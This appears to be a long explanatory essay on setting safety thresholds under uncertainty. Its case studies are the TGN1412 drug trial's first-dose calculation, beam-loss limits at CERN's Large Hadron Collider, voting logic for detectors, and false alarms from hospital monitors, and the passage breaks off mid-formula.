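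Formaldehyde is in dispute again, three decades after McClellan and North used it as their example. EPA finished a risk evaluation in January 2025. *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026) explains that in December the agency proposed to stop using the cancer estimate and long-term reference value recently produced by its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). EPA would base its short-term limit on irritation of the eyes and airways, and it still considers formaldehyde an unreasonable risk. It cited advisers' concerns that the IRIS values did not meet the legal standard of "best available science". Finkel argued in 1994 that such a standard cannot settle what to do when several models are plausible, because the choice among them also depends on which error people would rather make.

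## The TGN1412 drug trial: a large margin on the wrong quantity

TGN1412 was an experimental antibody that left six healthy men in intensive care after its first trial in people, in London on 13 March 2006. Its German developer, TeGenero, chose the volunteers' dose much as regulators set limits for chemicals, by taking a dose that had done monkeys no visible harm and dividing it by 500 instead of the usual 100. This larger margin failed because the cells that caused the men's reaction do not respond to the drug in monkeys, so the monkey dose had almost no bearing on what people could tolerate.

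### How TeGenero chose the first dose

T cells, which coordinate immune responses, normally need signals through two receptors to become active. TGN1412 could activate them through just one, CD28. The company TeGenero hoped to use the drug to treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and a cancer of another type of immune cell (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). It expected the drug mainly to increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

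That expectation came from rodent studies. Most T cells carry CD28, so it was surprising that the drug favoured one kind. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to investigate this may be the root cause of what went wrong.

Cynomolgus monkeys seemed a good choice for the safety tests because TGN1412 bound equally well to monkey and human CD28, and TeGenero believed that the exposed part of CD28 was identical in the two species. The monkeys tolerated 50 mg/kg every week for four weeks. Their blood showed moderate rises in some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals, but the animals did not fall ill.

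Jennifer Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, sets out how the human dose followed from that result:

| Step | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without visible harm in monkeys (the NOAEL) | 50 |
| Equivalent human dose, scaled by body surface area | 16 |
| After the usual minimum safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| After raising the factor to 160 | 0.1 |

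The calculation did not adjust for differences between monkeys and people in how strongly the drug acts, so the factor of 160 had to cover those differences along with every other uncertainty.

### Six doses in an hour

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approved the trial in January 2006. According to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the MHRA nor the ethics committee questioned a plan to dose eight volunteers within two hours. Both bodies knew that the drug might cause a dangerous release of cytokines. An immunologist writing on TeGenero's letterhead had told the committee that the risk was low but that nobody could completely rule it out.

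The first man received his infusion at 8 a.m. and the others followed at ten-minute intervals. By 9 a.m. six men had received TGN1412 and one had received a placebo. The last man received a placebo at 9:10.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six volunteers developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had lower back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. After eight hours, the median count of lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells, had dropped by 97%. The staff did not have this result as the emergency developed because an outside laboratory was analysing the samples.

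The six men went into intensive care 12 to 16 hours after their infusions, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They stayed there for 4 to 21 days, and all survived. Surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

Attarwala writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth received the drug. This is possible but not certain, since the sixth dose came an hour after the first and the earliest headache began after 50 minutes. A two-hour wait after the first dose would have revealed the reaction, whichever of the six men had received it.

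An MHRA spokesperson defended the short intervals by pointing to the large safety margin, according to the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. The margin therefore failed to protect the men and also became a reason for doing without another safeguard.

The MHRA found no fault in how the drug was made or administered. It blamed an "unpredicted biological action", as Day (2006) reports in *Agency criticises drug trial*. The evidence that serious reactions were rare in first trials, which commentators stressed, came mostly from ordinary chemical drugs. The MHRA had approved only about 40 first trials of antibodies like this one since May 2004. Even if none of 40 trials had produced a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7% of trials, by the exact version of the rule of three.

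### Why the factor of 160 did not protect the volunteers

Four years later, Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, traced the monkeys' tolerance to CD4+ effector memory cells. These are T cells that have been exposed to an infection before and can respond quickly to another. In people they carry CD28, and TGN1412 makes them release large amounts of cytokines. The drug cannot activate them in cynomolgus monkeys, where they lack CD28. TeGenero had checked that the receptor was similar in the two species, but the species differ in which cells carry it.

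A safety factor protects against error in the size of an estimate. If people are eight times as sensitive to a drug as monkeys are, a factor of ten covers the difference. It doesn't help if the estimate is of something irrelevant. The crucial cells could not respond to TGN1412 in monkeys at any dose, so the NOAEL depended mainly on when the researchers stopped raising the dose. They stopped at 50 mg/kg. The same calculation would have given a human dose of 0.01 mg/kg if they had stopped at 5 mg/kg, or 1 mg/kg if they had gone on to 500 mg/kg without seeing harm. The dose that is dangerous to people would have been the same in all three cases.

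A large enough factor would still have made the first dose safe, but the monkey data gave no reason to choose 16,000 rather than 160.

The UK government appointed an Expert Scientific Group, chaired by Gordon Duff, to investigate. It estimated how many of the men's CD28 receptors the antibody had occupied. When there is much more antibody than receptor, the share is approximately

occupancy = *C* ÷ (*C* + *K*),

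where *C* is the concentration of antibody in the blood and *K* is the concentration that fills half the receptors. In Sims's version of the calculation, a 70-kilogram man who receives 0.1 mg/kg has 7 milligrams in 2.5 litres of plasma, which makes *C* 18.7 nanomoles per litre. *K* is 1.88, so the antibody occupies about 91% of the receptors. The group's own range was 86.2% to 90.9%.

Applying the formula to the other doses shows how little the factor of 160 achieved:

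| Dose (mg/kg) | Share of receptors occupied |
|---|---|
| 16 | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |

Dividing the dose by 160 reduced occupancy by only nine percentage points, because the calculation started far above the dose at which the receptors fill up. (The formula somewhat overstates the last two figures, because at low doses the receptors use up much of the antibody.)

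The group's estimate may have been too high. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* describes a laboratory method that put the figure between about 45% and 80%. But even an estimate twice the true figure would have shown TeGenero that the first dose was likely to have a strong effect, so it would have been more useful than a wide margin on an irrelevant quantity.

### Starting from the lowest active dose

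The Expert Scientific Group recommended a broader approach to choosing first doses, mainly by adding the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in a person. They estimate it from experiments on human cells, the drug's binding to its target and any relevant animal data. Sims describes the difference as starting with the lowest dose likely to be active instead of the highest dose likely to be safe.

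She gives two dose estimates for TGN1412. The first is based on an experiment in which the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had developed the drug made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.003 mg/kg. The second estimate is about 0.001 mg/kg. It limits occupancy to 10% of the receptors because the drug stimulates its target rather than blocking it. The volunteers received about 30 times the first dose and 100 times the second. *Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance* reports that, by the Expert Scientific Group's comparison, a MABEL approach would have cut the starting dose at least 20-fold.

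MABEL can go wrong in the same way as the NOAEL if researchers test the wrong cells. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* explains that T cells circulating in human blood do not respond to TGN1412 because they first need contact with other cells in the body's tissues. An ordinary blood test would have suggested that the drug was harmless. Researchers reproduced the reaction only later, with methods such as fixing the antibody to a plastic surface. The occupancy calculation would have given a warning without any of these cell tests, because it depends only on binding.

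Receptor occupancy is the wrong measure for another class of drugs, the CD3 bispecifics. These cancer drugs attach to a T cell at one end and a tumour cell at the other, and they can set off a strong reaction while occupying few receptors. In *An FDA oncology analysis of CD3 bispecific constructs and first-in-human dose selection* (2017), Saber, Del Valle and colleagues calculated the first dose that each of several methods would have given for 17 of these drugs, and compared the results with the highest doses patients had tolerated or received. Methods based on receptor occupancy or the NOAEL gave doses close to or above those maximums. Doses producing 10% to 30% of the drug's full activity in human cells were acceptable.

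The older method can work well when animals do respond to a drug. ERY974, a CD3 bispecific antibody, caused cytokine release in monkeys at 1 microgram per kilogram but not at 0.1. Converting the lower dose to a human equivalent, as was done for TGN1412, and dividing by ten gives about 3 nanograms per kilogram. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports that the human trial started at that dose.

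Even a correct MABEL determines only the first dose. Later volunteers receive more, and some drugs go from almost no effect to full effect over a narrow range of doses. Suppose the response to a dose *d* is *d*ʰ ÷ (1 + *d*ʰ), with *d* measured in multiples of the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Tripling a dose that produces 10% of the maximum effect then raises the response to 25% when *h* is 1, and to 90% when *h* is 4. Sims suggests splitting a new dose over three days, for example 10%, then 30%, then 60%, so that doctors can stop partway.

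### Staggered dosing and the European guideline

The simplest safeguard is to give the drug to one person first and allow time for a reaction to appear before anyone else receives it. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the Expert Scientific Group recommended this in its interim advice. Staggered dosing requires no estimate of the safe dose, so even with the mistake about the monkeys it could have spared the other five men, though not the first.

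Dosing eight men on separate days also adds only about a week to a trial like this one. Waiting is a safe state, because healthy volunteers do not need the drug and are not harmed by the delay. Under the cost-ratio rule, even a small chance of a severe reaction justifies the extra week.

Someone still has to judge how long to wait. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every trial plan justify the interval and state how long laboratory results would take. Some harms appear later than any practical interval. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that showed no sign of liver damage when 43 patients took it for two or four weeks. In a longer trial, the first patient fell seriously ill in week 13. Seven others developed severe liver damage after the trial stopped, and five of them died.

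Waiting after the first dose gives no protection if that dose is a placebo. In the TGN1412 trial, one of the first four men, chosen at random, was to receive a placebo. If that had been the first man, and the others had been dosed together after an uneventful wait, all six men on the drug could still have fallen ill. Waiting after every dose avoids this, as does making sure that at least one of the first volunteers gets the drug.

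The European Medicines Agency adopted both MABEL and staggered dosing in its 2007 guideline on first-in-human trials. According to *Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance*, the agency told developers to use all the available evidence on a drug's effects instead of relying on the NOAEL alone, and introduced precautions between doses, including "sentinel" volunteers who go first. In 2016, a volunteer in France died after several daily doses of another experimental drug, BIA 10-2474. The agency revised the guideline the next year, giving more attention to repeated doses, later dose increases and rules for stopping a trial.

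Developers continued to use the NOAEL. *Guidelines for phase I clinical trials 2018 edition*, from the British drug industry's trade association (ABPI), still describes animal studies as a way to find a drug's margin of safety, measured by both dose and the drug's concentration in the blood.

The stricter approach still allowed TGN1412 to be tested. Researchers later gave the drug, under the name TAB08, to healthy volunteers at very low doses. According to *In or out of control*, it produced a sign of regulatory T-cell activation, the effect TeGenero had wanted, and the results led to trials in patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

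### The cost of very low starting doses

A healthy volunteer loses nothing from a low first dose, but a cancer patient may enter a trial because other treatments have failed. If the dose is too low to work, the patient's disease can progress while the researchers increase the dose for later patients.

The harm from starting too low depends on how far and how fast investigators have to raise the dose. Suppose a trial triples the dose at each step, treats three patients per step and spends four weeks on each step. Starting 100 times too low adds about four steps, so roughly 12 more patients receive an ineffective dose and the trial takes about four months longer. Starting 10 times too low adds about two steps. The number of extra steps grows slowly because each step multiplies the dose, whereas a starting dose that is far too high can injure everyone who receives it at the same time.

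Some trials have had to raise the dose a great deal. Researchers set the first dose of cibisatamab, another CD3 bispecific, at 0.052 milligrams, based on the most sensitive tests on human cells. According to *CEA-CD3 bispecific antibody cibisatamab with or without atezolizumab*, later patients received fixed doses of up to 600 milligrams, more than 11,000 times as much. The gap overstates how cautious the first dose was, because researchers raised the dose partly to overcome antibodies that some patients made against the drug. The trial gave each of the lowest doses to a single patient, which limited the number of people undertreated.

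Other starting doses were much closer to the limit. *A Phase I Study of PF-07062119, an Anti-GUCY2C/Anti-CD3 Bispecific Fc Antibody* reports a first dose of 45 micrograms and cytokine release at doses of 400 micrograms and above. The maximum tolerated dose was 800 micrograms for patients who had not first received a smaller priming dose, so starting at 20 times the actual first dose would have exceeded it.

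Drug companies have nevertheless pressed for higher starting doses. *Industry Perspective on First-in-Human and Clinical Pharmacology Strategies to Support Clinical Development* (2024) describes first trials of these cancer drugs as often long, with many groups of patients treated at successive doses. *An Innovative Approach to Optimize First-In-Human Minimal Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (Zhou, Kischel and colleagues, 2024) uses experience with one such drug to propose a better way to choose the first dose.

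Saber and colleagues found that a dose with up to 30% activity in human cells could be acceptable, which gave developers evidence for relaxing the rule. For example, *Phase 1, first-in-human study of TYRP1-TCB (RO7293583)* describes a melanoma trial that used the 30% level to set a first dose of 0.045 milligrams. The trial's highest dose was 0.4 milligrams, only about nine times the first.

*An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* tested a different rule, based on the NOAEL, for setting the first dose of ordinary chemical cancer drugs. The rule would have been safe in 82% of past cases and could have shortened the trials. In the other 12 cases, the first dose would have exceeded the maximum tolerated dose or the dose recommended for later trials, although doctors could have monitored for the harmful effects in all but one. The industry consortium warns that the rule may not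 suit drugs that stimulate the immune system, or drugs whose activity in the test animals is unknown. In its database, 60 drugs had unknown activity in the rodents used to test their safety.

MABEL remains the main method for powerful immune stimulants. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a September 2026 review, recommends it for drugs that combine an antibody with a cytokine, with the NOAEL as supporting evidence. According to the review, the resulting dose may be conservative, and mathematical models of the drug and the immune system are increasingly used to refine it. US regulators have also worked on simpler models. *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection of Immune-Activating Products in Oncology* (Saber, 2023) presents models that calculate the first dose from a target blood concentration and the rate at which the body clears the drug.

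## Beam-loss limits at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2015, CERN limited stray particles in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to keep the magnets from overheating. The limits wasted more time than they saved, so CERN tripled them for 2016. In August 2016 it cut them tenfold in one eighth of the ring, where it suspected a fault in a magnet. Both decisions relied on the same estimate of how much heat a magnet can take. Unlike drug developers choosing a first dose, CERN's engineers could work out afterwards what other limits would have done, because the collider records small beam losses as well as large ones.

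### Permits, monitors and the beam dump

The LHC steers two proton beams around a 27-kilometre ring. According to *Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016), each beam stores 362 megajoules at the design intensity, as much energy as a 200-metre train travelling at 155 km/h. Only the beam dump, a purpose-built block, can absorb a whole beam without severe damage.

The collider's safe state is a ring with no beam in it. To reach that state, the collider has to steer the beam out of the ring and into the dump before the magnets lose power, because otherwise the beam would drift into the surrounding equipment.

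An interlock triggers the dump using permit logic. Each system connected to the interlock has to keep signalling that it is ready, and the beam may circulate only while

beam permit = permit 1 AND permit 2 AND … AND permit *n*.

If one system withdraws its permit, or a broken cable stops the signal from arriving, the beam goes to the dump.

In 2016 the connected systems included more than 3,500 beam-loss monitors, as Lechner, Albert and colleagues report in *BLM Thresholds and UFOs*. These detectors sit outside the magnets and measure the particle showers that stray protons produce when they hit something. Each monitor compares its readings with thresholds for 12 periods, from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, and for 32 levels of beam energy. Any one monitor can trigger a dump.

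Permit logic makes missed beam losses rare, but false alarms add up across many monitors. If each of 3,500 monitors raised a false alarm once in 10,000 fills (a fill is one load of beam), about 30% of fills would end unnecessarily.

The thresholds in most of the ring guard against quenches. The main magnets are kept at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero because they carry current without resistance only when extremely cold. If stray particles warm part of a coil too much, the magnet quenches, meaning it stops superconducting. Other equipment then shuts it down, and it usually works again after some hours. Destroying a magnet takes far more heat. Auchmann, Baer and colleagues, in *BLM Threshold Strategy (UFOs and Quenches)*, give quench levels in thousandths of a joule per cubic centimetre and expect damage to begin at many joules.

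Dust causes most of these quenches. Grains less than a millimetre across enter the beam, scatter some protons and leave within about a thousandth of a second. Engineers call the grains UFOs, for "unidentified falling objects". *Study of dust-induced beam losses in the cryogenic arcs* (2021) attributes about a hundred beam dumps, eight quenches and several hundred lost hours to dust in the collider's first two runs, which ended in 2018.

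### Estimating the quench level

The quench level is the heat per cubic centimetre of coil that makes a magnet quench. Engineers convert it into a monitor reading:

reading at quench = (quench level ÷ heat per lost proton) × reading per lost proton.

If a quench takes 20 millijoules per cubic centimetre and each lost proton deposits 2 × 10⁻⁷ millijoules per cubic centimetre, the magnet will quench after 10⁸ protons are lost nearby. The threshold is the monitor's reading at that loss.

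Simulations supply all three quantities. The quench level is the hardest to check because attaching a heater to the coil changes how the coil cools. *Testing Beam-Induced Quench Levels of LHC Superconducting Magnets in Run 1* (Auchmann, Baer et al., 2015) therefore used real beam losses. Stray protons caused 17 quenches between 2009 and 2013, eight of them in deliberate tests. For several of these events, the paper compared the simulated heat received by the coil with the predicted quench level.

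The model predicted the quench level well for a nearly instantaneous loss. It gave 38 millijoules per cubic centimetre, and the coil had received at most about 36. Dust events last longer, so the liquid helium in the gaps of the cable has time to carry heat away, and published models of this cooling differ widely. In a 2013 test lasting about ten milliseconds, it took four times as much energy as expected to quench the magnet. That result was hard to interpret because the losses had come in short pulses and the equipment recorded the magnet's state only every five milliseconds.

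Auchmann and colleagues concluded that the true quench level for dust might be up to four times the model's figure, and proposed raising the thresholds for short losses by that factor. They called the assumption optimistic. A designer following the strictest version of fail-closed design would have kept the lower figure until more tests supported the higher one. The engineers could accept an optimistic assumption because a wrong guess would delay them by some hours and reveal the error. They expected a few quenches and planned to use them to find the best settings.

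The first evidence came in July 2015, when dust caused a quench at 91% of the threshold reading. Several events at about 70% had not caused one. Papotti, Albert and colleagues took this as proof that the estimate was about right in *Macroparticle-Induced Losses During 6.5 TeV LHC Operation*. Later quenches also agreed with the model, according to *Special Losses During LHC Run 2* by Mirarchi, Arduini and colleagues, so the quench level was no longer an uncalibrated estimate.

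### The strict limits of 2015

For 2015, CERN chose the highest thresholds that it expected to prevent every quench caused by dust. That year, in the arcs (most of the ring) and the sections next to them, dust triggered 12 beam dumps without a quench. Lechner and colleagues found that only one of the 12 had possibly prevented a quench, and three quenches still happened.

The strategy failed largely because removing the beam takes too long. A proton goes round the ring in 89 microseconds, and the beam leaves one to three turns after a monitor exceeds its threshold. Many dust events were over by then, so the dump achieved nothing. Others kept growing, and in two of the three quenches losses rose for another one and a half to two turns after a monitor triggered a dump. Lechner, Salvachua and colleagues (2019), in *BLM thresholds*, estimate that preventing such quenches requires thresholds at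 about a third of the quench level.

Papotti and colleagues put the time to refill the ring after a dump at two to three hours or more, and Auchmann and colleagues expected a quench to cause more than eight hours of downtime. On those figures, the 11 unnecessary dumps wasted 22 to 33 hours. The one useful dump prevented a quench but still required a refill, so it saved five or six hours. Even if a quench caused 12 hours of downtime, the dump would have saved nine or ten, less than half the time wasted.

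Under the cost-ratio rule, dumping the beam saves time only if the share of dumps that prevent a quench is larger than the time lost to a dump divided by the time lost to a quench. A dump loses two to three hours and a quench loses eight, so the threshold is 25% to 38%. At most 8% of the dumps in 2015 prevented a quench.

### Tripling the limits

CERN multiplied the thresholds for dust by 1.5 for the last two weeks of proton running in 2015 and then doubled them for 2016. The arcs and adjoining sections had four dumps and three quenches in 2016. The beams collided for about 1,800 hours that year, compared with 700 in 2015, and the dump rate fell from about 17 to about 2 per 1,000 hours.

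The higher thresholds don't fully explain the improvement, because dust events had also become much rarer. Their rate usually falls as the collider runs, for reasons nobody fully understands. 2016 had only about half as many sizeable dust events as 2015, despite the longer running time. Lechner and colleagues call it a coincidence that both years had three quenches.

The monitors' records make it possible to separate the two effects. Lechner (2021), in *UFO BLM threshold strategy for Run 3 (arcs/DS)*, applied different thresholds to the dust events that CERN had recorded. With the 2015 thresholds, 2016 would have had 11 dumps instead of four and just as many quenches. He did the same for all four years from 2015 to 2018, counting three hours for each dump and 12 for each quench:

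| Thresholds, compared with 2015 | Dumps without a quench | Of which prevented a quench | Quenches | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one third | 173 | 6 | 3 | 555 |
| The same | 35 | 1 | 8 | 201 |
| Three times as high | 6 | 0 | 9 | 126 |
| As CERN actually set them | 17 | 1 | 8 | 147 |

The strictest settings would have prevented six of the nine quenches but caused 167 unnecessary dumps. Lechner and colleagues had reached a similar result for 2016 alone. Strict limits throughout the ring would have caused a dump every 17 hours of collisions on average and affected 71 of the year's 173 fills. One or two of the three quenches would probably have happened anyway.

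Such a comparison is seldom possible for a safety parameter. The boiler operators in the first section could not tell which shutdowns were false alarms, but CERN's engineers usually could, because their records showed whether the loss had died away before the beam left the ring. They also had records of every event that came close to a threshold without crossing it.

The comparison counts only hours, which is its main weakness. *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project* (Brüning and Zerlauth, 2025) describes every quench as a violent process with some unavoidable risk of damage. During the years in the table, a design flaw in the collider increased this risk. After a quench, flowing helium could carry metal debris into the housing of a protective diode and cause a short circuit. CERN limited the beam energy partly for this reason and fixed the housings during the shutdown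 that began in 2019.

The table shows how large that risk would have to be to change the conclusion. Compared with the loosest settings, the strictest ones cause 167 more dumps and six fewer quenches, so they save time only if a quench loses more time on average than about 28 dumps, or 84 hours. If a damaged magnet would stop the collider for 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, a quench would have to damage a magnet about 3.6% of the time to justify the strictest settings. Quenches are routine when CERN trains magnets to carry higher currents, and one sector had 64 before reaching its present energy, which suggests that the usual risk is well below 3.6%.

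### Why Sector 12 received the opposite default

In June and August 2016, engineers saw a sudden voltage change in one of the bending magnets in Sector 12. They suspected a short circuit between two turns of its coil. If they were right, the magnet might be damaged by a quench, or by the rapid removal of current from the whole sector that follows a quench in any of the sector's main magnets.

CERN cut the thresholds throughout the sector by a factor of ten, to less than a third of their 2015 level. Three of that year's four dumps in the arcs happened in that sector. Lechner and colleagues estimate that the same settings would probably have prevented four of the six quenches in 2015 and 2016. One of the other two developed so fast that the lower threshold might not have prevented it.

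Sector 12 had a stricter beam-loss limit because a quench there might have destroyed a magnet, although its magnets quenched no more easily than those elsewhere. Replacing a magnet means warming up about three kilometres of the ring and cooling it down again. In a healthy sector, a quench interrupted operation for some hours, so CERN accepted a few quenches to avoid many needless dumps. Nobody had confirmed the short circuit in Sector 12, but a chance of damage of only a few percent per quench was enough to justify the stricter limit. The limit also caused fairly little disruption because it applied to only one sector.

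Lechner considers strict thresholds suitable only when CERN needs to prevent quenches for a reason other than avoiding lost time. Even then, he does not recommend the 2015 settings, because they prevented hardly any quenches and caused a fair number of unnecessary dumps.

CERN made similar exceptions elsewhere. The quench detectors on some focusing magnets compare the voltages of two coils, so they can miss a quench that affects both equally. Because noisy cabling would have made more sensitive detectors trip falsely, CERN instead reversed the 2016 increase in beam-loss thresholds at the most affected magnets, which caused no premature dumps that year. For magnets with few spares, Auchmann and colleagues had proposed settings about three times stricter than in the arcs. Quenches were also less likely at these magnets, so they could expect the stricter settings to do less good.

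Some of these exceptions turned out to be too strict. Dust caused 14 beam dumps in the straight sections of the ring in 2016, up from seven in 2015. CERN had kept thresholds low at some magnets there while it studied whether the detectors would miss a quench, and in July it concluded that it could raise them. One short stretch had accounted for about a third of the dumps, and it had only one more in the three months after the change.

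Maintenance has risks too. Dust events become more frequent after long shutdowns, especially near newly installed magnets. Work in Sector 12 during the winter of 2016–17 probably let air into the vacuum pipe, where it froze, and losses at that spot caused 67 beam dumps in 2017.

### Moving the monitors

Better measurements can reduce both misses and false alarms. Until 2013, CERN placed the beam-loss monitors in the arcs beside the focusing magnets, where it expected the beam to stray. But dust can fall into the beam anywhere, including inside the much longer bending magnets between them. According to Auchmann and colleagues, a loss at one end of a group of magnets could produce a reading 70 times stronger than the same loss at the other end. To catch dust at the far end, CERN would have had to dump the beam for losses near the monitor that were 70 times too small to cause a quench.

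During the 2013–14 shutdown, CERN moved more than 700 monitors to the joints between bending magnets, which reduced the ratio between the strongest and weakest readings to between two and four. *Beam Diagnostics Examples from High Energy Colliders* (2020) reports that the move made the system 30 times more sensitive to dust in the bending magnets while leaving enough monitors to protect the focusing magnets. The remaining variation still explains many needless dumps, because a harmless event close to a monitor can look like a dangerous one further away.

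### Voting between channels

Engineers can also combine several measuring channels using voting logic. Suppose that each channel misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false trip on 1% of the occasions when there is no danger, and that the channels fail independently. In one-of-two logic, either channel can trigger a shutdown, so the system misses only 0.01% of dangers (1% × 1%) but gives a false trip on about 2% of safe occasions. In two-of-two logic, both channels have to agree, so the system misses about 2% of dangers and gives a false trip on 0.01% of safe occasions.

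In two-of-three logic, the system fails only if at least two of the three channels fail. For a failure probability *p*, the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or about 0.03% when *p* is 1%.

| Logic | Misses | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-of-three logic makes both missed dangers and false alarms more than 30 times rarer than a single channel does. If only missed dangers matter, one-of-two logic is better because it misses a third as many as two-of-three logic and uses one fewer channel.

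These results depend on the channels failing for different reasons. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from something all the channels share, such as a power supply or a software error. All the channels then fail together 0.1% of the time. The miss rate rises to about 0.12% for two-of-three logic, four times the figure in the table, and to about 0.11% for one-of-two logic, 11 times the figure. Adding more channels of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

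A wrong threshold is a shared cause of failure that voting does not correct. If three channels all use the same mistaken quench level, they will all give the same wrong result.

Voting would not have prevented the needless dumps of 2015 either, because the monitors had correctly measured real losses. A vote between neighbouring monitors could also miss a dangerous event that only the nearest one detected clearly. CERN's software for counting dust events does record an event only if more than one monitor detects it, but missing a small event there only means losing a data point. For protection, a single monitor is enough to dump the beam.

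### The 2022–2026 run

When the LHC restarted in 2022 after a three-year shutdown, CERN raised the energy of each beam from 6.5 to 6.8 teraelectronvolts. At the higher energy, a magnet tolerates about 20% less heat and each lost proton deposits 7 to 8% more, so about three quarters as many lost protons are enough to cause a quench. Small dust events are much more common than large ones, so the number of quenches could rise proportionally more than this threshold falls. Lechner estimated that the dust events of 2015–2018 might have caused more than 20 quenches at the new energy, instead of about nine.

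Before the restart, he set out three options: tolerate quenches everywhere, apply strict thresholds only at vulnerable magnets, or apply them everywhere until CERN knew how much dust to expect. If the dust returned to its 2015 level, tolerating quenches everywhere might lead to ten or more in 2022 alone.

CERN chose to tolerate quenches at most magnets and set stricter limits at vulnerable ones. Morales (2023), in *BLM thresholds and beam losses for protons and ions*, lists lower thresholds at two magnets that lacked one of their quench heaters, which help spread a quench's heat through the coil, and at 35 whose bypass diodes might be faulty. It is less clear how lenient the other thresholds were, because Morales gives a basic setting of three times the quench level and a multiplier of 0.333, which taken literally puts the threshold at the quench level.

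From 2022 to 2024, dust caused 45 premature dumps and five quenches, fewer quenches than Lechner had feared. Dust events became much more frequent after the shutdown, but Lechner, Barnes and colleagues report in *Dust-Induced Beam Losses in the Large Hadron Collider* that the rate then fell much faster than it had after 2015, when recovery took almost two years. The low number of quenches is therefore only weak evidence that the thresholds were well chosen.

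CERN kept adjusting other thresholds based on operating data. In 2023 it intended to allow a loss of 40 kilowatts over 84 seconds at the collimators, blocks that remove protons from the edge of the beam. Three beam dumps that spring happened at only 12 to 32 kilowatts because the thresholds on monitors near the collimators were too low. After CERN raised several thresholds, a dump in July happened at 309 kilowatts over a shorter period, close to the new target of 300 for that period.

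For that autumn's run with lead ions, CERN decided in advance how it would revise the limits. It would start the collimator thresholds at 20 kilowatts, raise them in 10-kilowatt steps if necessary, and reduce the multiplier for the next fill if a magnet quenched. The plan relied on tests of a new system that used bent crystals to steer stray ions away. When a crystal lost its alignment with the beam, the losses appeared in different places, and some monitors triggered dumps at a small fraction of the intended limit. CERN raised many of those thresholds during the run, and Morales recommended more margin for misaligned crystals in the next run.

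CERN's working group on these thresholds held its 114th meeting in June 2026, around the scheduled end of the run. Its engineers will have to set the limits again for the upgraded collider, which CERN plans to run at 7 teraelectronvolts. Brüning and Zerlauth expect a larger share of dust events to disrupt the beam after the upgrade.

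## Hospital monitors and the cost of false alarms

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Most of these alarms need no action, and staff who hear hundreds of them may respond slowly or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A false alarm at the Large Hadron Collider wasted a few hours but did not make the next alarm less effective, because a machine dumped the beam every time. A hospital monitor can only call a nurse, so its false alarms may also lead staff to miss real emergencies. Researchers have shown that false alarms are extremely common, but have much weaker evidence about how much harm they do.

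### Why monitors start with strict limits

A manufacturer doesn't know which patients its monitor will serve. A heart rate of 135 may be an emergency in one patient and usual in another with a long-standing rhythm disorder. Missing a cardiac arrest can be fatal, while a needless alarm takes about a minute of a nurse's time. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should sound under the cost-ratio rule whenever the chance of an arrest is above about 0.01%. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately choose settings with low specificity, so many harmless readings set off an alarm.

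Hospitals can change these defaults, and they sometimes tighten them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), during March 2013. UCSF had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130. It had also turned some silent text messages into audible alarms, including the one for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. It had relaxed a few other settings, such as the one for very short runs of abnormal beats.

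One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above UCSF's limit. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced about 30,700 alarms in six days, or 211 an hour. Half were for heart rate and half for atrial fibrillation. The manufacturer's looser limit would probably have prevented most of the heart-rate alarms.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

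Even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. During the month that Drew and colleagues studied, 17 of 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in 48,173 hours of monitoring, or about one arrest every 2,800 hours. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of arrests and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the hours without one. The share of its alarms that are true is

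*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

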